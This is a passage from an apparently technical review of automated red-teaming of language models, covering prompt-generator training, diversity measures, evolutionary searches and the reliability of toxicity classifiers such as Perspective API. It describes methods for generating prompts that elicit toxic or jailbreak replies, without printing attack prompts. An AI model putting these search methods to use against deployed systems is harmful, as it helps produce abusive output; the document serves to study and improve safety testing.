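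The generator uses a training method called a GFlowNet, which aims to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward instead of always producing the best one. Without repairs to the target, the generator still tended to stick to prompts that succeeded easily. Three of its example prompts ask how to find someone's home or whereabouts. With repairs, the examples cover violence, privacy and hate.

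To compare the two versions, the researchers trained a target to refuse the prompts from one and attacked it with prompts from the other. The version with repairs succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against a target trained on the ordinary version's prompts, while the ordinary version succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against a target trained on the repaired version's prompts. The ordinary search had evidently missed many prompts that work. The repairs added only about 6 percent to the training time.

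The paper also proposes a measure of diversity based on categories of harm, because prompts can be far apart in embedding space and still belong to the same category. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to a category, and the measure is in effect the share of prompt pairs whose categories differ. It detects the collapse into privacy questions, but it would be less useful for toxicity testing if racist and homophobic replies both counted as hate. The classifier in these experiments also rewards replies that give dangerous help, so the experiments are partly jailbreak tests.

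Because the target is retrained after each round, a prompt from the fifth round worked on a model that had already changed four times. The original may not have the same weakness, so a tester who wants to describe the original model needs to run the later prompts on it.

### Choosing goals before trying to reach them

Beutel and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and split the search into two steps. First, a language model lists many goals, or extracts them from attacks that people wrote for an older dataset. The example prompts for these goals are varied but rarely work. Reinforcement learning then trains a generator to write prompts that do work, and rewards it for staying close in meaning to the example for each goal.

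Many prompts still had the same style, such as requests for satirical articles on different subjects. The researchers therefore had the generator make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for departing from its earlier attempts. To measure style separately, they removed the part of each prompt's embedding that varied with the goals. They also penalised long prompts, because the generator had learned to make prompts look different by adding arbitrary text.

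With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, ordinary reinforcement learning had an embedding diversity of 0.02 and a success rate of 96 percent. The full method reached 0.14 and 79 percent. An untrained generator had the highest diversity, at 0.24, but succeeded only 1 percent of the time, so a diversity score means little without a success rate. The curiosity method scored 0.08, and its success rate varied widely around 69 percent. Beutel and colleagues found its prompts "fairly uniform to the human eye", even when the measures suggested variety.

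Their own generators had a related weakness, because varied goals made the prompts more varied but did not ensure that the target failed in as many ways. Generators that made several attempts achieved the specific goal only 3 percent of the time.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, also use two stages, but begin with novelty instead of goals. In the first stage, the generator learns to write prompts that differ in wording and meaning from others in the same batch, with no reward for toxicity. A second model paraphrases the best of these prompts. The second stage trains the generator to elicit toxic replies, while a KL penalty that gradually weakens keeps it close to the first-stage model. The target answers each prompt several times, and only the most toxic reply counts.

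To choose between versions of the generator, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of diversity, D, and toxicity, T:

2DT/(D + T)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of toxicity and diversity, where diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the texts repeat each other. This penalizes imbalance, so values of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, while two values of 0.5 give 0.5. On a small Llama model, ToxiPrompt scored 0.779, and CALM, the best of four rival methods, scored 0.680. ToxiPrompt had a modest lead in toxicity, at 0.651 compared with 0.610, but was much less repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.030 compared with 0.232.

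The comparison somewhat favours ToxiPrompt, because its training rewarded low Self-BLEU and the researchers used the harmonic mean to choose which version to keep. The choice of measure also affects how the other methods compare, since CALM is more varied than a gradient-based method by Self-BLEU but less varied by the share of word pairs that are unique. Three people rated ToxiPrompt's replies as more harmful than those from the other methods, but they saw examples drawn from each method's 30 most harmful replies. Their ratings support the claim about toxicity but do not test the claim about diversity.

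### Archives and species

An evolutionary search can keep its prompts varied by limiting which ones compete with each other. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, and its successor RainbowPlus store prompts in an archive divided into cells. By default, each cell in RainbowPlus pairs a category of risk with a style of attack. A new prompt competes only within its own cell, so a very successful prompt about one subject can't displace a weaker one about another.

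People have to design the cells, and Zhao and colleagues point out that Rainbow Teaming also needed hand-written instructions and a starting set of human attacks. With a grid, researchers can measure coverage as the share of cells that contain a successful prompt. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which trains generators with a similar archive, reports a 19.33 percent improvement in "behavior coverage" over earlier methods. Such figures apply to the categories the researchers chose, and Shelar and Desell note that the search can miss a failure that fits none of the cells.

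Their own extension of ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S, forms groups during the search and calls them species. The most successful prompt in each species is its leader. The distance between two prompts is

0.7 × (half the embedding distance) + 0.3 × (the difference between their replies)

where the difference between replies is calculated from eight Perspective API scores. A new prompt joins the nearest species if its distance from the leader is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where five or more similar prompts can later form a new species. Each species keeps at most 25 prompts, and the search stops using a species as a source of parents after it has failed to improve seven times.

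The replies have little influence on these groups, at least at the start. Among the 100 seed prompts, the difference between replies contributed about 2 percent of a typical distance. Changing the two weights therefore mainly changes how easily the distance between prompts falls below the limit of 0.25. The same seeds formed no species when only the prompts counted, seven with the chosen weights, and ten with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

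In the first results, from January 2026, Shelar and Desell reported that ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the original, and covered a wider range of topics. Each version was run five times. Most of the prompts ToxSearch-S found were no more toxic than the original's. The comparison fixed the number of generations rather than the number of prompts tested, so one version may have tested more prompts than the other.

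In the June 2026 comparison with ToxSearch and RainbowPlus, which allowed 1,000 tests per run, ToxSearch-S no longer had an advantage in peak toxicity. Its median peak was the lowest of the three, though not significantly, and its best score rose more slowly during the runs.

Shelar and Desell compared the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, and the diversity ranking depended on the measure. Every RainbowPlus run was more varied than every ToxSearch-S run by average embedding distance, but ToxSearch-S had more clusters. The clustering program counts a cluster only where at least three prompts lie close together and ignores isolated prompts, so fifty entirely different prompts would contain no clusters. ToxSearch-S therefore found more groups of similar prompts, which is useful for studying a weakness in detail but does not mean it found more weaknesses.

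Even the number of species depends on how the program runs. ToxSearch-S ended with 14 to 34 species when it ran as one process and 27 to 52 when four processes shared the same 1,000 tests, but the peak toxicity did not reliably change. The difference probably comes from the order in which the program adds prompts to the population, so finding more species doesn't necessarily mean that the target has more kinds of failure.

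### Evidence for a claim of coverage

A claim that one method covers more than another should hold at the same success rate, with the same number of tests and on more than one measure. Researchers should also read the prompts and replies, since people noticed repetition that the measures did not detect. These checks don't show how many failures remain.

A more direct test is to train the target model to refuse everything one search found, then attack it with a different search. If the second search still succeeds, the first missed something. The 31.28 percent result in *Active Attacks* is strong evidence of such a gap. The 0.07 percent result is much weaker evidence that the better search found everything, because it shows only that the search covered most of what one other method could find.

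Testers could also estimate the number of missing failures by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose people sort the results into kinds of failure and find 20 kinds in one search, 15 in the other, and 10 in both. The second search found half of the kinds in the first. If it also found half of all kinds, there are about 30 in total, and the two searches together found 25 and missed about 5. The real number is probably higher, because searches that use similar generators and the same classifier tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same difficult ones.

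## What does a toxicity classifier's score measure?

EvoTox and ToxSearch both get their scores from Perspective API. The score estimates how likely a reader is to call a text toxic, not how bad the text is. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the text resembles the comments Jigsaw used to build the classifier.

### From human ratings to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw had comments labelled for toxicity. Jigsaw paid workers on the platform Crowdflower to rate online comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers also answered yes-or-no questions about whether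 each comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity.

Jigsaw then trained neural networks to predict these labels from the words of a comment, with a separate model for each attribute. The severe toxicity model uses the same ratings as the general toxicity model but detects only "very toxic" comments. A later version, trained on 38 million records, covers 18 languages.

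Jigsaw also released some of its labelled data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that almost 9,000 people rated the comments, usually with three to ten raters per comment. A model trained on such data can learn to predict the share of raters who found a comment toxic. According to Perspective API's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

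Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions replaced "and" with "or", so a rude comment counted as toxic even if nobody would leave because of it. These labels therefore do little to train a model to score a roast that the user asked for lower than an unprovoked insult. Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away at all, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

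### Turning six scores into one

EvoTox uses the highest of six scores as a prompt's fitness. The table compares the highest score with the mean for two replies with invented scores.

| Attribute | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Insult | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Profanity | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Identity attack | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Threat | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
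| **Maximum** | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| **Mean** | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Reply A, which is mainly an insult, scores higher by the maximum, and reply B, which is somewhat offensive in several ways, scores higher by the mean. If A's insult score rose from 0.40 to 0.70, its maximum would rise by 0.30 but its mean by only 0.05. If its threat score rose from 0.02 to 0.32 instead, its mean would rise by the same 0.05 and its maximum would not change. A search using the maximum would therefore score the reply no higher, even though it had become much more threatening.

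If the scores were true probabilities, the sum of reply A's six scores, 0.78, would be the average number of attributes a reader finds in it, and the mean would be that number divided by six. The maximum, 0.40, would be a lower limit on the chance that a reader finds at least one attribute. That chance would be 0.40 if the attributes overlapped completely, 0.78 if they never overlapped, and about 0.60 if they were independent.

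Both methods also involve a judgement about how much each attribute matters. The maximum treats every attribute as equally important, so an affectionate love scene that scores 0.9 for sexually explicit content ranks above an insult that scores 0.7. The mean counts overlapping attributes more than once. A racist insult may raise the scores for insult, identity attack and severe toxicity together, while a calmly worded threat may raise only one. ToxSearch avoids choosing between the two methods by using the general toxicity score, but the weighting in that score depends on what Jigsaw's raters found toxic.

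### What a score of 0.7 means

Corbo and colleagues interpret the score as a confidence level. They rely on *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a set of 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether a language model continues them with toxic text. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it with isotonic regression. This method fits a curve that never decreases to the share of comments that people labeled toxic at each raw score. After calibration, about 70 percent of the comments that score 0.7 should be toxic.

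That holds for the comments used in the calibration, but Hartmann and colleagues object that half of those comments were toxic, which is true of almost no real collection of text. They call the score uncalibrated and argue that it does not correspond to how severe a text's toxicity is, how common toxicity is, or how many people would agree that the text is toxic.

Bayes' rule shows how much the even split can matter. Let s be a score calibrated on a collection that is half toxic, and π the share of toxic texts in the collection that someone wants to test. If toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in the calibration set, the probability that a text with score s is toxic is

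sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

When half of the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has a 0.7 probability of being toxic. When one text in ten is toxic, that probability falls to about 0.21, and when one in a hundred is toxic, it falls to about 0.02. Most replies from a chatbot with safety training are civil, so a single reply that scores 0.7 may well be harmless.

*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective API's scores on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Five trained labellers applied Perspective's definition of toxicity to 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the tweets should have been toxic, but each labeller marked only between 12 and 103 as toxic. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about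 0.2. This is close to what Bayes' rule gives when one text in ten is toxic, although a stricter standard among the labellers could also explain the gap.

The classifier was much better at ranking the same tweets. It scored a randomly chosen toxic tweet higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90 percent of the time. The evidence favours Hartmann and colleagues on what a particular score means, but the classifier's ability to rank explains why a search can make progress with such scores.

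A search that just compares general toxicity scores only needs them to rank texts correctly. Other steps depend on the scores' numerical values. Taking the maximum of six attributes assumes that 0.4 for insult and 0.4 for threat are equally serious or equally likely. EvoTox's halving rule depends on the value 0.35, and ToxSearch counts a prompt as an elite if it reaches 70 percent of the best score. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score twice as high doesn't make a text twice as likely to be abusive, so ToxSearch's 70 percent cutoff has no fixed meaning.

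The number of toxic replies a tester reports also depends on the threshold. Gehman and colleagues call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5, other researchers use 0.7, and Perspective API recommended 0.8, according to Vidgen and colleagues. One candidate in their data received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would not measure severity. A mildly rude remark that almost everyone recognises as rude could score 0.9, while a veiled threat that few people notice could score 0.3. EvoTox's results may include an example. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated 60 replies on a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5. This is good evidence that the search found worse replies. But in preliminary runs, EvoTox's scores levelled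 off at an average of 0.35. If the rated replies scored close to that, the experts found text with moderate scores very toxic.

A tester who needs real probabilities can recalibrate the scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did. The tester takes replies from across the range of scores, has people label them, and fits a new curve. For the election tweets, this reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets not used in the fitting. Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking, and extra labels were helping less by the time the researchers reached 1,000.

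The result still depends on who does the labelling. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. The probability that a reader will find a text toxic is an average over a group of readers, so a different group would give a different number.

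### Known errors

The classifier was trained on comments written by people, but a toxicity search applies it to text written by a model. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88 percent agreement on 100 human-written documents, but 80 percent on 100 texts generated by GPT-2. The samples are small and GPT-2 is an old model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

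Some errors occur because the classifier doesn't see the surrounding conversation. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API tends to flag counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate, because its words resemble those of an attack. The API also does badly when researchers use it to measure related concepts. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels for political incivility. The researchers' choice of tool is partly to blame, since incivility and toxicity differ.

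Identity terms caused errors in Jigsaw's early tests, where the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The model had learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. This worked well for the terms on the list, but someone had to decide which terms to include.

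Later studies found that the classifier still flagged LGBTQ+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often. These errors matter for EvoTox because it searches for prompts that may draw racist or homophobic replies, and such prompts usually mention the groups concerned. The classifier could therefore give a civil answer about gay people a higher toxicity score than a real insult.

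The classifier can also miss toxic text, which is just as serious an error for a search. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses implicit hate, which a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. If a model answers with a polite paragraph suggesting that some ethnic group can't be trusted with money, the classifier may give the reply a low score, and the search will drop the prompt.

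Scores cannot be compared across languages either. Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Someone who applies one threshold to every language could conclude that a model is safe in Hindi when the classifier is just missing toxic Hindi text.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This is about 85 words of English, or a quarter of a 2,000-character reply. A reply that opens politely and becomes insulting in the third paragraph would get a low score, so the search favours prompts whose replies are insulting near the start. A tester can avoid this by splitting replies into shorter pieces and using the highest score, but a long reply then has more chances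 of a false alarm.

### Changes without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, and users could not keep an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020. The paper reports a 49 percent fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

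Many of the largest changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club whose name includes an English sexual term dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for an obscene sentence about breaking a table over someone's back rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer classifier was evidently better on these examples, but a researcher who compared new scores with old ones would have mistaken its improvement for a change in the language models.

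Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the replies in HELM, a benchmark that covered 37 language models and had been running for less than six months. The share of toxic replies changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes of rank, because a model can drop in rank when another model's score improves. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where 1st is the least toxic, although its replies were the same.

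Retraining the classifier can disrupt a search in progress. EvoTox compares each new prompt with a parent that it scored earlier, so if the classifier changes in between, the parent may have an outdated high score that no new prompt can beat. To compare two finished searches, testers would need to rescore all the replies with one version of the classifier, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for research in general.

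### The same classifier as filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues counted 223 papers that used Perspective API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate the models. Google and DeepMind report that they filtered data with it. When a developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data and evaluate the model, the evaluation can't detect the filter's mistakes.

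If a developer uses a toxicity classifier to remove every training text that scores above 0.5, the filter will remove many harmless posts in African-American English, because the classifier scores them too high. The classifier recognises antisemitism only at a very basic level, so coded antisemitic texts stay in the data and the model learns from them. When the developer tests the model with the same classifier, the model's coded antisemitic replies also get low scores. The model therefore appears non-toxic, and the developer can't tell from the results that it has become worse at understanding African-American English.

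This problem also affects a search guided by the same classifier the developer used as a filter. The toxic texts most likely to survive the filter are those with low scores, but the search discards prompts whose replies score low, so it concentrates on the kinds of toxicity the developer has already removed. Using a classifier trained on different labels would help, as would having people read a random sample of the low-scoring replies.

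### After Perspective API

Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new users in February and isn't directly helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can check how closely a replacement's scores match. The published scores can't guide a new search, because a search produces new replies that need scoring. From January 2027, anyone repeating the EvoTox or ToxSearch experiments will need another fitness function, and their results won't be comparable with the original results.

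Detoxify, an open classifier from Unitary, is the closest replacement. Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it largely reflects the same definition of toxicity as Perspective API. A tester can download it and keep using the same version, and could also use its weights to guide a gradient search. But it covers only seven languages, and according to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A search that uses it may therefore collect friendly replies full of swear words.

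Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes another service with attributes similar to Perspective API's, including insult and profanity. Its definition of toxic content also uses the words "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" but omits the condition about leaving a discussion. EvoTox would need few changes to use this service, but the service also runs on Google's computers, so testers would still depend on a system they don't control.

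OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into thirteen categories. Testers call the model by a name that always refers to the latest version, so the model could change without notice. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the categories as predefined policies, such as those on hate and violence, so the endpoint would probably direct a search towards breaches of OpenAI's rules rather than ordinary rudeness. *ExpGuard* also describes Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which assigns levels of severity. Severity is closer to what many testers want to know, but there are only a few levels, so many prompts would tie.

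*Optimus* (2025) used only the OpenAI endpoint's yes-or-no flag. Such a flag gives the same result for a near miss as for a completely civil reply, so a search has nothing to improve on until its first success. Shelar and Desell's search for illicit advice avoided this problem by using a category score. *Optimus* also built its own classifiers from language models, treating a model's refusal as the sign that a text is toxic. The best of them, based on Llama 2 Chat, reached an average F1 of 90.3 percent and outperformed both OpenAI's flag and Perspective API with a threshold of 0.5. However, a search that used refusal as its fitness function could also reward text that the model refuses for reasons other than toxicity.

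Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, let the tester choose the definition and write it into the guard model's prompt. If that prompt prohibited dangerous advice instead of insults, the search would move from toxicity towards jailbreak testing. Two tests with the same guard model may therefore measure different things, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers rarely keep careful records of these prompts.

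### Language models as judges

A general language model can also be used to judge toxicity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such judges with human labels on 766 Reddit posts about AI. The definition of toxicity came from Perspective API, with some extra rules for borderline cases. People labelled 112 of the posts toxic. In the table, precision is the share of posts flagged by the judge that people also called toxic, and recall is the share of toxic posts that the judge flagged. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

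| Judge | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Three people who labelled the posts independently agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.69, about as well as the best judge agreed with the final labels. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers only the more heated half of the sample and uses a version of kappa for three raters.

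The choice of judge would change what a search finds. GLM-4-32B missed 62 percent of the toxic posts, so a search using it would discard many toxic replies. GPT-5-mini missed almost none, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic. The share of false positives rises when toxicity is rarer. If only 1 percent of the replies were toxic and the judges made errors at the same rates as on Reddit, about 6 percent of the replies GPT-5-mini flagged would be toxic, and about 14 percent of those GPT-5.4-mini flagged.

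These judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, but a language model can also rate severity. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, rejected Perspective API and Detoxify because their scores represent likelihood rather than severity, and asked two small models to rate texts from 1 to 5 instead. On a set of English texts, the correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Gemma 3 4B. Joh and colleagues chose Gemma because it was cheaper, and rated more than 4.6 million posts for about $20, so cost is no longer a serious objection to this kind of judge.

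A five-point scale gives a search less guidance than a score with many decimal places. EvoTox accepts a rewrite that ties with its parent, so it would often move between prompts with the same rating. This might help it leave a plateau, but it could also continue for many generations without improving. Averaging several ratings of each reply would produce finer differences but would require more calls to the judge.

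Language models may also judge toxicity better than classifiers do in languages other than English. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared a dedicated toxicity classifier and several language models with human judgements in nine languages. The classifier beat all the language models only in Chinese, and its scores correlated poorly with people's judgements in the other languages.

The main advantage of using a language model as the judge in a toxicity search is that it can read the whole conversation, including the request for a roast or the question that makes a "yes" hateful. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges single posts without the surrounding discussion, so their results don't show how well a language model uses that context.

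A judge can also bring back the circularity that Perspective API caused. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective API partly because it could change between tests. They graded toxicity with Claude Haiku instead, which was also one of the four models they tested. If Claude Haiku fails to recognise some kind of insult, it may both write such insults and grade them as non-toxic. A judge from a different developer would reduce this risk, but models trained on similar text may still miss the same insults, so the tester would need human labels for at least some replies.

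## How far can a high score found by search be trusted?

A search tries many prompts and reports the ones with the highest scores, which tends to make the target model look more toxic than it is. The classifier that scores the replies overrates some of them, and the search picks these out along with the toxic ones. Replies to the same prompt also vary, so when each prompt is scored on a single reply, the highest score is partly due to luck. Testing a high-scoring prompt again removes the luck, but the classifier may well make the same mistake about the new reply.

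### How a search collects the classifier's mistakes

Suppose that a reply's score is its real toxicity, on the same scale, plus a classifier error. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions, the share of an above-average score's excess that comes from error is, on average,

σₑ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

where σₜ is the standard deviation of real toxicity among the replies and σₑ that of the errors. With invented numbers, let σₑ be 0.10. If the target's replies range from civil to vicious and σₜ is 0.15, error accounts for about 31 percent of the excess. If safety training makes nearly all replies civil and σₜ falls to 0.05, error accounts for 80 percent. A reply that scores 0.30 above the average would then owe 0.24 of that to the classifier. The classifier is no worse than before, but it has less real toxicity to find.

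A search can also amplify the classifier's errors. If the classifier scores replies that mention a certain group as too toxic, the search keeps the prompts that led to those replies and produces more like them. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking what it was meant to measure.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that high scores become unreliable when toxicity is rare, although they did not use a search. They made a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic in three ways: removing documents with high Perspective API scores from its training data, rejecting continuations that a second classifier rated toxic, and steering the model's internal representations away from toxic text. With all three combined, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of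 a non-toxic prompt would score above 0.5 fell from 44 percent to 1 percent.

Human raters then judged 300 continuations from each version of the model, in a sample that deliberately included more high-scoring continuations than a random one would. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each continuation. They found far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, most continuations that the classifier rated as probably toxic were false positives.

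In this top range, the scores also lost most of their value for ranking continuations. For continuations of toxic prompts, the rank correlation between the scores and people's judgements was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the one trained on the most heavily filtered data. For non-toxic prompts, it was negative for both models. The samples were small, because only about 45 of each 300 continuations were in the highest score band. For the model with all three treatments, Welbl and colleagues could find only three such continuations.

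Many of the errors involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of the original model's continuations and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2 percent of those above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent false positives and the rest unclear.

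Jigsaw has retrained the classifier since 2021, and the model in this experiment only continued text, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. But a search on a chatbot with safety training similarly has few toxic replies to find and selects for high scores.

### Later evidence of over-optimisation

Zhao and colleagues tested for over-optimisation directly. They used a second classifier, which had not been used in training, to judge the replies to prompts from several trained generators. The success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, which only maximises the first classifier's score, fell sharply. Generators trained to reach a moderate success rate lost less, and some with low success rates even did better on the second classifier. This fits the idea that harder optimisation produces more misleading scores. However, the second classifier came from DaNLP, a project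 that builds tools for Danish, and the replies were presumably in English, so its scores may not be reliable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides much more human evidence, but about jailbreaks. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench and used an automatic judge to flag replies that seemed harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies on a five-point scale, from clear refusal to full compliance. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but swaps their percentages. The counts fit its remark that higher ratings were rarer, so people apparently rejected about 78 percent of the flagged replies they rated.

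The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, with small random changes to the spelling. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. Human ratings also showed no clear tendency for replies to become more harmful as the attacks progressed.

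Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This result understates how accurate judges are in general, because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals. It is more relevant to the output of a search, which consists of replies that some judge has flagged. Toxicity classifiers may do better, since an insult is often easier to recognise than a useful answer to a harmful request.

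Methods that search harder probably over-optimise more. EvoTox makes 50 tests per run and doesn't train its generator, so it has few chances to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. A generator trained on tens of thousands of scored replies has many more. Such a method can be expected to produce results like the polite reply about children and parents that Hong and colleagues' classifier flagged.

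### Luck in the best of many replies

Even a perfect classifier would not prevent a search from overstating its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tests 50 prompts, each of which has a true mean score of 0.20, the average over a very large number of replies. Single replies vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the search scores one reply to each prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 will on average be 2.249 standard deviations above the mean:

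0.20 + 2.249 × 0.10 ≈ 0.42

The search would return a prompt that scores more than twice its true mean, even though none of the 50 prompts is better than the others. The expected maximum score keeps rising as the search tests more prompts.

| Replies scored | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 (one run of EvoTox) | 0.42 |
| 1,000 (about one run of ToxSearch) | 0.52 |
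| 2,000 (one run of ToxSearch's latest successor) | 0.54 |

Real toxicity scores can't fall below zero. Most are low, but a few are much higher, so the reply that scores highest by chance could stand out even more than it does here.

Real prompts also differ from one another, so the top-scoring prompt usually has an above-average true mean as well as lucky replies. Suppose the true means of the 50 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the scores of replies to each prompt vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.08. The combined standard deviation is still 0.10, and the best score is still about 0.42. By the same formula used for classifier error, luck accounts for 64 percent of that score's excess over the average. New replies to the winning prompt would score about 0.28 on average.

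ToxSearch scores each prompt on a single reply, so a prompt can get a high score by luck. Shelar and Desell acknowledge this, and their later versions of the tool also score each prompt once. In the June 2026 version, a lucky reply can also decide which prompt leads a species. The paper on the November 2026 version notes that the same prompt can draw different replies, but the tool still uses only one. When Shelar and Desell collected the best prompts from their ten original runs, they kept the highest score for any prompt that appeared more than once, which makes those scores depend slightly more on luck.

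EvoTox has a similar weakness. A parent prompt keeps the score of its first reply until a rewrite equals or beats that score. If the first reply was unusually toxic for that prompt, EvoTox can reject better prompts for several generations. It also scores each reply by the highest of six attribute scores, so an overestimate of any one attribute can inflate the result.

How much a lucky reply matters depends on the claim. Shelar and Desell want to describe the worst-case risk, so a lucky reply still counts, because the target did write it and could write something like it for a real user. A single insult is enough to show that a model can produce insults, but not that a particular prompt reliably provokes them, or that one model is more toxic than another if the two searches ran different numbers of tests.

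Luck distorts comparisons between methods less when each method runs the same number of tests. The results for EvoTox and random search were each the best score from about 50 replies, so luck raised both. A method whose scores vary more would still have an advantage, since it could reach a higher maximum with the same average.

### Scoring fresh replies

To correct for luck, the tester stops the search, freezes the list of winning prompts and sends each one to the target again, perhaps 30 times. The tester discards the score from the search and reports the average score of the new replies, along with the share that exceeded the toxicity threshold. If the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 30 has a standard error of about 0.02. In the first example, the prompt that had scored 0.42 would probably average between 0.16 and 0.24.

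The share of replies above the threshold is often more informative than the average score, because a prompt that usually gets civil replies may occasionally get a vicious one. Thirty replies are too few to rule this out, since even if none of them is toxic, the true rate could be almost 10 percent at 95 percent confidence.

A tester who retests 20 prompts and reports only the best average is again choosing partly by luck, although the effect is much smaller. If all 20 had a true mean of 0.20, the best average would be about 0.23. The tester can avoid this problem by reporting all 20 averages, or by choosing the best prompt on one batch of fresh replies and measuring it on another.

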